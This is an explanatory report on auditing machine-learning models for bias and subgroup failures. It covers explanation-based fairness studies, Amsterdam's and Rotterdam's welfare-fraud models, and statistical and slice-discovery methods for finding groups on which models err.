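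Most research on this question has been qualitative or has covered only a few methods, according to Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They ran a larger test on models that detect hate speech, using 16 variants of feature attribution. To measure whether a prediction was biased, they swapped the words that identified a group, for example replacing "Black" with "white":

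individual unfairness = | probability for the original comment − average probability after the swap |

If the swap lowered the probability of hate speech from 60 to 52 percent, the individual unfairness would be 8 points. The team then checked whether the attribution scores of the identity words predicted this number.

The best methods did this well. For 4,000 predictions about comments that mentioned race, the team separated the half with the highest attributions for identity words from the rest. Average unfairness was 5.02 points in that half and 0.09 in the other. Asking a separate large AI model to judge the predictions worked less well. The 399 it flagged as biased had an average unfairness of 4.42 points, compared with 2.35 for the rest. Wang and colleagues also report that signals from explanations helped people audit predictions for fairness. But the method needs a list of identity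 words, so its users know in advance what kind of bias to look for.

Choosing between whole models was harder. The team averaged the absolute attributions of identity words over a validation set, which gives a global explanation much like a SHAP ranking. They used these averages to rank up to seven versions of a model, some trained or instructed to be less biased, and compared the ranking with the models' individual unfairness on a separate test set.

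Some attribution methods ranked the models well for some types of bias, but none did so consistently. Measuring individual unfairness directly on the validation set worked better and often took less computation. It gave exactly the right ranking for models that follow written instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that training a model to be less biased can also change how its attributions behave, so attributions from different models may not be comparable.

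In a footnote, they report that neither approach did better than chance at predicting differences in error rates between groups on the test set. This matters more for subgroup failures than the main result, because individual unfairness measures how much a model relies on identity words, not how often it errs. One training method reduced individual unfairness on race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false positive rates between comments about Black and white people rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points. The validation sets, of 200 to 500 comments, may have been too small to predict error gaps.

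These experiments used models whose developers were not trying to deceive anyone, but a developer can train a model so that its explanations look harmless while its predictions stay biased.

### What developers read into a ranking

Developers also normally average attributions. Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten people who develop machine-learning models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail. All ten used rankings by mean absolute attribution somewhere in their work, for example to check that the top features were reasonable. Some pointed out that such a ranking can hide a rare feature with a large effect.

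Seven of the ten then examined a model that predicted either high income or the risk of death. They first saw the usual ranking, then three alternatives:

- Range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest attribution.
- Typical range leaves out the most extreme 5 percent at each end.
- Frequency is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three most important.

The rankings often differed. In the income model, capital gain (profit from selling investments) ranked third by average but was among the top three features for only 20 percent of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average (0.43 compared with 0.73) but were in the top three for 34 percent. Capital loss ranked eighth by average but second by range because a few people had unusually large losses.

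With the usual ranking, participants tended to focus on three to five features. After seeing the alternative rankings, they were less sure that they understood the model, and one did not know which ranking to trust. The researchers had hoped to reduce participants' confidence, because they thought the usual ranking made people overconfident. Both versions included plots of every individual attribution, but these plots alone had not made participants doubt the simple picture the usual ranking gave.

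One participant noticed blood pressure in the frequency ranking, looked closer and found a group of patients with a diastolic pressure below 20. Such a low value is hardly realistic, so the participant suspected missing or mistyped data. The global summary helped the participant find a problem that nobody had mentioned, but only by suggesting where to look. Nobody checked whether the model's predictions for those patients were wrong.

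The study did not ask participants to find a subgroup failure. It had no comparison group, so some of the extra doubt could have come from spending longer with the model. Participants also worried that comparing four rankings would take too much time at work.

Okeson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which even experienced developers misused explanation tools and trusted them too much. Adebayo and colleagues describe an experiment with linear models of house prices, in which participants struggled to spot mistakes even when they could see the weight of every feature.

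### How lay people judge fairness

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) compared global and local explanations. They trained two versions of a model on the public COMPAS data to predict whether defendants would reoffend, with race as a feature. In one version, being African American clearly raised the predicted risk. In the other, they had adjusted the training data so that race had little effect.

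Each of 160 participants saw one version, with one of four types of explanation, and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. One global explanation listed the weight of each feature, and the other gave statistics about the training data. One local explanation listed changes that would have reversed the prediction, and the other described similar defendants.

Participants rated the first version as less fair overall, so they did react to its use of race. For a few defendants, changing race alone would have reversed the prediction. Local explanations helped participants distinguish these cases from the rest better than global ones did. This makes sense because a local explanation can show that a defendant would have got a different prediction if he had been white. A list of weights is the same for every defendant, so the reader has to work out when race makes the difference.

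Participants' existing opinions also affected how fair they judged the model to be. Global explanations made predictions seem even fairer to participants who already trusted machine learning. About a third of participants thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they did not rate the first version as less fair. An explanation can show that a model uses race, but readers may disagree about whether that is a defect.

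More information can also make a bad model look better. For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built a model that predicted that every Black man would fail the US bar exam and everyone else would pass. The model was 93.7 percent accurate because most candidates pass. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been 94.8 percent accurate.

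The team showed 83 people eight candidates, with the model's prediction for each. One group also read background on the model, a second group saw its accuracy statistics as well, and a third group also saw charts of each candidate's features and profiles of similar candidates. All the added information was correct, but none of it was useful for judging whether the model was fair.

People in the third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two groups. On a scale from 1 to 7, the first group rated the model's fairness on race at 3.9, and the other two groups rated it at 4.8. In the first group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully worked out the rule.

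Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender. The experiment therefore does not show that an honest global explanation would have failed. It is closer to a supplier choosing the most flattering evidence, which could easily happen to an approver who relies on the supplier's documents.

A much larger study, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), found that explanations can make people more suspicious of a biased model. It tested local explanations, including SHAP, on 818 people without machine learning expertise. The better people understood a biased model, the more bias they saw in it and the less they trusted it. Showing each feature's effect explicitly also helped people detect bias more accurately, but only slightly (0.22 standard deviations).

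However, participants had an easier task than an approver looking for an unknown defect, because the survey asked whether the model included "potentially discriminating factors" and the explanations named the features. Kaufman and colleagues also found that changing the display so that people noticed less bias could increase trust without making the model fairer.

### Showing people the gap

An organisation can tell people about a bias instead of expecting them to infer it from an explanation. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. Participants were less biased on sex and ethnicity with the charts than when they decided alone, but only slightly fairer than with recommendations alone.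 The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so participants had nothing to discover. The study suggests that people may respond to a bias once someone has measured it and shown it to them.

Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested whether people could find the worst-treated group when shown results for every group. They built a dashboard showing four fairness measures for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers, including how often it suggested vacancies to each group. The data were artificial and contained planted biases. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, none of whom needed technical training.

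Each participant chose a characteristic, such as age, and named the most disadvantaged group. Of the 70 participants, 42 were right and 4 named the wrong group. Most of the others gave vague answers, such as "gender" instead of "women". The median score on a test of how well participants understood the measures was 43 percent, and people with higher scores were no better at finding the group. Those who spent longer on the task did better.

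This task was easier than finding an unknown defect because participants only had to compare groups that the dashboard already listed. The dashboard's four measures, like New York City's impact ratios, did not use outcome data, so they could not show for whom the suggestions were wrong. The dashboard also replaced the results of very small groups with the words "not enough data".

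## What happened when Amsterdam tested a readable welfare model?

Unlike the designers of the job-seeker dashboard, Amsterdam compared groups on a real model that people could read, and it had records of investigators' findings. It made the comparison before launch and again in a live trial.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications that might contain serious errors. Normally a caseworker sends suspicious applications to an investigator, who can demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists who obtained several versions of the model. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

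### Reading the model

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, so its curves could be inspected. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. It did not use gender, nationality or age as features, and the developers also left out postcodes because they could act as a proxy for ethnicity.

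Objections from people who read the list of inputs led to changes in the model. An earlier version used year of birth. In March 2022, the Participation Council, which represented welfare recipients, objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, according to the City of Amsterdam. The developers removed age and other potentially discriminatory variables, but the council still wanted the city to abandon the project.

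The list could not show whether the remaining features were proxies. If migrants had moved more often, for example, the number of addresses would partly reflect nationality. *The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) therefore recommends comparing a model's performance between groups as well as making it understandable. According to the published accounts of Smart Check, the bias was found through that comparison rather than from the curves.

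The curves also could not reveal a mismatch between the training data and real applications. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and investigators had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy". In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. A model trained on such data will give scores that are too high for ordinary applicants. The size of the error depends on the odds, meaning the chance that an application merits investigation divided by the chance that it does not:

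real odds = odds implied by the score × (odds among real applications / odds in the training data)

Suppose half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications merit investigation. A score of 0.56 implies odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Among real applications, the odds are 1.27 × 0.07/0.93, or about 0.10, so an applicant at the threshold has roughly a 9 percent chance of meriting investigation, not 56 percent.

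### The test on past applications

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' methodology, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, gives the results. The model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag non-citizens than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

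The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

These comparisons treat a staff member's judgement as correct. The city admitted that deciding what was worth investigating was partly subjective, so a "false positive" is a case where staff disagreed with the model. Some of those staff judgements may also have been biased.

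### Four measures of the same model

Each of these findings depends on what "more likely to be wrongly flagged" means. The journalists calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flagged / everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / everyone who did not merit investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
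| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged / everyone flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the false discovery rate. Both results are correct for the same predictions. Of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, about 530 did not merit investigation, and the model flagged 137 of them. Of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, about 403 did not merit investigation, and the model flagged 177 of them. But it also correctly flagged about 354 non-Dutch applicants, compared with 209 Dutch ones, so false alarms made up a smaller share of the non-Dutch flags.

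The size of the bias also depends on the measure. An innocent non-Dutch applicant was 70 percent more likely to be flagged than an innocent Dutch one, but the false positive share was 29 percent higher for non-Dutch applicants.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It thought the false discovery rate measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups. The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because the city only has to check the people the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires an estimate of how many unflagged people had made no serious mistake.

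However, the false positive share can hide harsh treatment of innocent people in a group where few people are innocent. Suppose only 10 percent of one group's applications are in order, and a model flags all of those. The group's false positive share is 10 percent. In another group, 90 percent of applications are in order and the model flags 15 percent of those, for a share of 13.5 percent. The second group looks worse off, although the model flags every innocent person in the first.

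No threshold would have made all four measures equal across the groups, because staff thought a larger share of non-Dutch applicants merited investigation. The figures imply 60 percent, compared with 47 percent of Dutch applicants. A model that flagged 30 percent of innocent applicants and 50 percent of the rest in both groups would have equal false positive rates. But its false discovery rate would be 40 percent for Dutch applicants and 29 percent for non-Dutch ones, and its false positive share would be 16 percent and 12 percent, respectively.

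When groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot have the same false positive rate, the same false discovery rate and the same success in finding real problems in every group. Lighthouse Reports goes further and calls it mathematically guaranteed that narrowing the gap in false positive rates will widen another gap. That claim is too strong, because a model could narrow all four gaps at once by becoming worse. For instance, it could flag 20 percent of non-Dutch applicants at random and adjust its flags for Dutch applicants to match.

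Choosing a measure therefore partly means deciding which harm matters most, and the law offers limited guidance. According to TU Eindhoven's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such measures match the legal test for discrimination.

### Reweighting the training data

To reduce the bias by nationality, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse.

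Suppose investigators had labelled 600 of 1,000 non-Western cases and 450 of 1,000 Western cases as worth investigating. Counting each of those 600 cases as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 400 as 1.25 splits the non-Western group evenly between the two labels. Weights of 1.11 and 0.91 do the same for the Western group. The model can then no longer improve its predictions by using other features as proxies for nationality, at least on average.

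On past applications, this almost eliminated the difference in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the bias against men, which the city had not tried to correct, remained, and the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially.

The journalists later found that the reweighting had also increased the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children. The rate for full-time parents was already higher before the correction. A city spokesperson confirmed that the city's own bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

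Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that treating migrants equally overall would not guarantee fair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. The results the city gave the journalists covered sex, three age cutoffs, two ways of grouping people by citizenship and two kinds of parenthood, but no combinations of these.

In spring 2023 the city entered Smart Check in a public register of government algorithms. In Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* (machine-translated into English), the city wrote that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city was comparing the model with caseworkers, using past applications. The entry now marks the tool as out of use but still contains the claim.

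### The live pilot

The city used the reweighted model on incoming applications from June to August 2023, according to the journalists' dates. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26 percent. Staff went through a checklist for each flagged application before deciding whether to send it to an investigator.

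The bias by nationality returned in the opposite direction, and so did the bias by sex:

| Who did the screening | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | Roughly equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Dutch | Women |

Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The published accounts do not say how many people were in each group, which is needed to judge whether this difference reflects a real fault or chance. If half of the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong, a 22 percent difference would mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. A model that treated the sexes equally would still produce a difference at least that large by chance about 13 percent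 of the time. If nearly all the flags were wrong, the same 22 percent difference would be much harder to attribute to chance.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. He said he would have found it hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The city's formal, more cautious reason was that it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Çapkurt objects that nobody can do so, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable.

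That standard also meant that Amsterdam, after stopping Smart Check, went back to screening by caseworkers, whom its own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Project manager Paul de Koning and some of his colleagues had wanted more time, perhaps 12 months, to keep testing and improving the model.

### What remains unexplained

Nobody has established why the bias reversed. It may have been chance, the people who applied in summer 2023 may have differed from those who applied in 2021 and 2022, or the staff who checked the flags may have used different standards. The threshold was probably too low, as Lighthouse Reports suggests, which would explain why the model flagged so many people but not why the errors shifted from non-Dutch to Dutch applicants.

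Accounts also conflict on whether the model worked. The journalists found that it led mostly to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. The City of Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, although the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The journalists and the city may have counted cases at different stages, since applications flagged by the model had to pass the checklist before an investigation began. The model was also difficult to compare with caseworkers because, according to the journalists' methodology, it fully replaced their screening during the pilot, so the city had no parallel results from them.

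It is unclear which applications the four measures describe. The 29 percent difference in false positive share is consistent with the 30 percent that the city found on past applications. But the implied shares of applicants who merited investigation, 47 and 60 percent, look more like those in the training data than those among ordinary applications. If the measures come from the training data, the false positive rates may be a poor guide to what real applicants would have experienced.

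Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them totals. When it repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not recreate the original split between training and test cases, so outsiders cannot check that the test cases were kept out of the training data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to broadly the same conclusions.

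### Rotterdam's untested model

Amsterdam's unanswered questions arose because it ran tests and shared the results. Rotterdam, which used a welfare model from 2017 to 2021, told the journalists that it had never run code designed to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The model's files included a script to check whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among those with high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. The city also said that it suspended the model after similar internal assessments found bias. This is hard to reconcile with its first statement unless those assessments used other methods or came late.

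Rotterdam's model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked all its welfare recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year.

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained and examined the model. To isolate the effect of gender, they scored everyone once as a man and once as a woman and compared the results, much as a partial dependence plot does. With this and other tests, they found that being a woman, being young, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised a person's score.

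They could not check whether the model was wrong more often about those people, because Rotterdam refused, on privacy grounds, to release data on who had actually broken the rules. The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50 percent more accurate than picking people at random, but that figure was for everyone combined.

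## Which tests find subgroup failures directly, and what are their limits?

Rotterdam withheld outcome data from the journalists, but an organisation that has such data can count its model's errors directly. The simplest method is disaggregated evaluation, which Amsterdam used to compare named groups. Other methods search for groups that nobody has named.

### Counting errors by group

A disaggregated evaluation requires cases that the developers kept out of training, the true outcome of each case and a record of who belongs to which group. The calculation takes seconds. The usual difficulty is the number of cases, because a small group gives an imprecise estimate:

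95% margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √[ accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / number of cases ]

If a model is right on 85 percent of the cases tested from a group, the margin of error is about 10 points with 50 cases and 3 points with 500. With 50 cases, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 75 to 95 percent. Only 5 percent of the hospital's patients are on dialysis, so it would need the records of about 10,000 patients to include 500 on dialysis.

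Evaluators also have to choose a measure that allows a fair comparison between groups. Suppose a model detects 80 percent of skin cancers and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless moles in every group. Its accuracy is 89.5 percent in a group where 5 percent of the moles are cancerous and 85 percent in a group where half are, only because the cancer rates differ. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, found that a real skin-cancer model's accuracy differed significantly between groups, apparently for the same reason, but its AUC did not.

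In their second example, a chest X-ray model ranked patients about equally well in every racial group, so its AUC did not differ significantly between groups. But at the chosen threshold, the share of ill patients whom the model labelled healthy did differ, which an evaluator who reported only the AUC would have missed.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even the best possible model for every group may perform unequally, because the data differ between groups. The paper recommends also comparing people who are alike in other relevant ways. Suppose a model gets 10 percent of images from new scanners wrong and 20 percent of images from old ones, whoever the patient is. If 80 percent of men and 20 percent of women are scanned on new machines, the error rate is 12 percent for men and 18 percent for women. Comparing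 men and women scanned on the same type of machine shows that the scanners cause the difference, but women will still get wrong results more often until someone replaces the old scanners.

### Combinations of characteristics

A model can pass every test that compares groups by a single characteristic and still fail on combinations of characteristics. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that flags every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. If the four groups are the same size, the model flags half of each sex and half of each race, so comparisons by sex and by race would both show no difference.

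The number of tests grows quickly when an auditor checks combinations of attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a subgroup can include people with a yes, people with a no, or both, for each attribute. That gives 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 subgroups, not counting the whole population. If the model works equally well for everyone and the auditor tests each subgroup at the 5 percent level, about 2,950 will show a significant difference by chance.

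The Bonferroni correction prevents most of these false alarms by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, but it can also miss real failures. The hospital's model is wrong about 18 of the 50 dialysis patients and 102 of the other 950. If dialysis made no difference, 18 or more errors among 50 patients would occur about 5 times in a million. This is strong evidence of a failure if the auditor named dialysis in advance. But with 59,048 tests, the corrected threshold is 0.85 in a million, so the dialysis result is not significant. Limiting the search to combinations of at most four attributes leaves 4,520 subgroups and raises the threshold to 11 in a million, which is high enough for the result to be significant.

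Sutariya and Petersen's software lets users limit the search in this way and set a minimum group size. It also runs fewer tests by comparing each subgroup only with people who differ from it on every attribute, such as young women with older men. This shortcut can miss differences between subgroups. In the example from Kearns and colleagues, the software would compare Black men with white women and report no difference, because the model flags everyone in both groups.

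A computer can easily check 59,048 subgroups, but 30 attributes would produce about 206 trillion. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast algorithm can find subgroup failures in every dataset, even if it considers only groups defined by attributes joined with "and".

Their proof links auditing to agnostic learning, which was already known to be hard. In agnostic learning, an algorithm must find a simple rule that predicts a label better than guessing, even if no rule predicts it perfectly. To audit false positives, the auditor takes only the people whose true label is negative and uses the model's decision as the label to predict. If the rule "women over 60" helps to predict whom the model flagged, then women over 60 have an unusual false positive rate. Conversely, a large enough group with an unusual rate provides a rule that helps to predict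 the model's decisions. A fast method for either problem would therefore also solve the other.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing For Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, 2024) presents a fast approximate method for auditing data that follow a bell curve, but it works only for groups whose boundary passes through the population average. Each such group contains half of all people, so the method offers little help with small groups. If the boundary can be anywhere, no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful audit even for bell-curve data, under common cryptographic assumptions.

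These results concern the worst case, and ordinary learning algorithms often work well on real data. Kearns and colleagues used simple regressions to search for unfairly treated groups in data on crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes. An auditor can confirm the problem in any group found this way by counting errors, but a badly treated group may still exist even if the search finds none.

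Their measure of unfairness also gives small groups little weight:

unfairness = share of people who are in G and true negatives × | false positive rate in G − overall false positive rate |

For the dialysis patients, the measure is 0.04 × |0.40 − 0.08|, or about 0.013. A gap of 2.6 percentage points would give the same result in a group whose true negatives made up half of all patients. Weighting by size makes the measure easier to estimate from limited data, but an auditor who accepts anything below 0.02 would approve the hospital's model.

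### Searching for groups without labels

Slice discovery is an automatic search for subsets of the data on which a model does badly. It can find groups that nobody has recorded, but it still needs the true label of each case. The process has four steps:

1. Represent each case as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases have similar numbers.
2. Group cases that have similar embeddings and similar errors.
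3. Describe each group in words.
4. Check on fresh cases that the model really does badly on whatever fits the description.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the first three steps. Their software, Domino, uses embeddings that place images and phrases in the same space, so that a photograph of snow is close to the word "snow". It assigns each image to the groups for which this product is largest:

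P(group) × P(embedding | group) × P(true label | group)^γ × P(model's prediction | group)^γ

Raising γ makes the images in a group more alike in their errors but less alike in appearance. Domino describes a group by averaging the embeddings of its images, subtracting the average for the group's most common class, and choosing the phrase that best matches the result.

Domino was tested on 1,235 problems created with known weak groups. Some groups were rare in the training data, some lacked a spurious signal that the model relied on, and some had many wrong labels. Domino identified 36 percent of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For everyday photographs, its first description named the correct group in 35 to 41 percent of problems, depending on the type of weakness. When the cause was a spurious signal, sorting photographs by their true label and the model's prediction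 worked better than Domino's grouping step.

Domino missed almost two thirds of the groups known to exist, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools can give a false sense of security, and they recommend running standard evaluations as well.

The fourth step matters because people often draw the wrong conclusion from a group of errors. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to recognise an object. The students described where they thought the model did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers then looked for other photographs that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 points below normal.

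| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, a similar tool | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs in a group from either tool, it was correct 60 percent of the time, about the same as the tools' overall rate of 61 percent. So a clear theme is not a sign of a real weakness, probably because the tools select the failures within a theme. If a model misses 20 of 200 photographs of broccoli on pizza, a tool could show the user only those 20. Three students looked at each group, and for 75 percent of the tools' groups they did not all give the same description.

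### Explanations built into the search

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept bottleneck model, whose reasoning is partly readable because it first predicts concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then bases its diagnosis on them. CB-SLICE takes the cases the model got wrong and finds the concepts that most influenced those diagnoses. It then groups cases with similar predictions for these concepts and names the concepts that most determine which group a case belongs to.

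The team tested the method on four image collections with known weak groups. The table shows the share of the ten most typical images in a discovered group that really belonged to the matching weak group:

| Images | Known weak groups | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Land birds on water, water birds on land | 62% | 83% |
| Faces | Blond men, women with heavy makeup | 64% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs | Cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 86% | 91% |
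| Pairs of digits | Two 1s without a red tint, two 2s | 41% | 100% |

However, CB-SLICE had an advantage because its concepts included background, hair colour, makeup and the red tint. Anyone with those labels could have found most of these groups by comparing error rates. The method also works only with concept bottleneck models, and it may do worse if the concept labels are incomplete.

The main benefit of CB-SLICE is that it can suggest why a model fails on a subgroup. The model classified about 80 percent of land birds on water correctly, so the background alone did not explain its errors. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had wrongly judged to be medium-sized, and about 94 percent of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. A developer could then collect more pictures of medium-sized land birds.

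*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from descriptions instead. A language model generates descriptions of possible weaknesses, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and a second model scores how well each object fits them. The method then checks whether errors become more common as the score rises. This can reveal failures that depend on how objects relate to each other, which a search for similar images may miss. In tests on object detection, 73 percent of the top ten matches belonged to the known weak groups, compared with 63 percent for other methods. But the researchers had corrected all errors outside those groups, which made the search easier than it would be in practice.

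### When patient data are missing

Hospitals often have medical images without the patient's age or details of the equipment. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CAPRA, a method that trains software to predict characteristics such as age band, sex and image quality from the image itself. It corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with real records. An evaluator can then compare the diagnostic model's performance between the estimated groups. For eye photographs, most of the improvement came as the share of images with records rose from 2 to 5 percent.

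The team hid the real records and later compared them with CAPRA's estimates, using the characteristic most closely linked to errors in each collection:

| Images | Agreement with real records | Performance gap, real groups | Performance gap, estimated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 83.3% | 4.9 points | 19.0 points |
| Skin | 81.7% | 33.4 points | 10.8 points |
| Chest X-rays | 70.5% | 6.3 points | 22.5 points |

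CAPRA placed most patients in the right group but estimated the gaps poorly. Its estimate was less than a third of the real gap for skin images and almost four times the real gap for eye images.

Random mistakes in assigning people to groups normally make the gap between the groups' error rates look smaller. Suppose two equally large groups have error rates of 30 and 10 percent, and the software assigns 20 percent of each group to the other. The estimated rates are then 26 and 14 percent, so a 20-point gap looks like 12 points. The inflated gaps for eye images and X-rays suggest that the mistakes were not random. For instance, a blurred image could cause errors in both CAPRA and the diagnostic model.

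An evaluator could use CAPRA to decide which records to collect, but should measure the gap with real records. CAPRA also works only for characteristics that show up in the image, so it could not identify patients who live alone.

### Language models

Text has no fixed list of features, and people may disagree about whether a passage is wrong. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) avoids this disagreement by comparing how well two language models predict the same text. For each of about 80 million words, it records the context and the probability each model gave the word. A small neural network then learns 3,000 patterns in these records. *BEHAVIORBOX* keeps the patterns where the two models clearly differ, and another language model describes them.

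Two of the models, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, had almost the same perplexity, an overall measure of how badly a model predicts text (9.86 and 9.80 for the smaller versions). Yet comparing them revealed more distinct differences than comparing models with clearly different scores. For example, Llama was better at predicting quotation marks and tabs, and OLMo was better at semicolons and commas. The researchers also tested eight predictions about which model would use a certain word or symbol more often when larger versions of the two wrote freely, and six were right.

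BehaviorBox compares two models, so it cannot detect a weakness they share. If both predict Welsh equally badly, Welsh will not appear in the results. The findings are also only hypotheses, because BehaviorBox finds the patterns and measures the differences on the same text.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, address the danger that the strongest pattern in a search is partly luck. An auditor using their method, JANUS, lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as "the question is long", before looking at the errors. For each property, JANUS calculates:

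lift = error rate with the property − error rate without it

It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has no real connection with the errors, so its lift shows how large a difference chance can produce. For any threshold, JANUS estimates the share of false findings:

estimated false share = (number of real properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of real properties that pass

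Suppose an auditor tests 40 properties with a threshold of 20 points. If 5 percent of decoys pass, about 2 of the 40 properties should pass by luck. So if 4 properties pass, roughly half of these findings are probably false. JANUS sets the threshold to keep this estimated share of false findings at or below 10 percent. It then checks the remaining patterns on fresh questions, where the lift must be at least 10 points in the same direction.

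The team tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, on 160 questions that required looking up codes in tables. The model got 65 percent wrong when finding a project's code took three lookups and 7.5 percent wrong when it took one. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of them closely related to it. It confirmed none of the patterns on samples from two public tests. In a separate analysis of one sample, questions about texts with many names had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than other questions, but the difference shrank to 5 points on new data.

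The decoys added little. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, confirmed the same six patterns when combined with the same check on fresh data, and it gave fewer false alarms. After the researchers shuffled the errors to remove any real pattern, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5 percent of runs on one of the public samples, compared with 1.4 percent for Benjamini–Hochberg. Checking on fresh data reduced false findings for both methods.

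Strict checks also miss real failures. In simulations with samples of the same size, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time. It succeeded about 80 percent of the time only when the difference was at least 36 points. The lack of confirmed patterns on the public tests therefore does not show that the model worked equally well on every type of question.

### Comparison with global explanations

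| Method | Data required | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global explanation of predictions | The model and a set of records | An expert's time to interpret it | Errors that look reasonable, and small groups |
| Results by named group | Outcomes and group labels | Collecting labels and enough cases | Groups that nobody named |
| Search through combinations | The same, with many more cases | Computing time and fresh data | Unrecorded groups, and small ones after correction |
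| Slice discovery | Outcomes and good embeddings | People to interpret groups, and fresh data | Many real weak spots |
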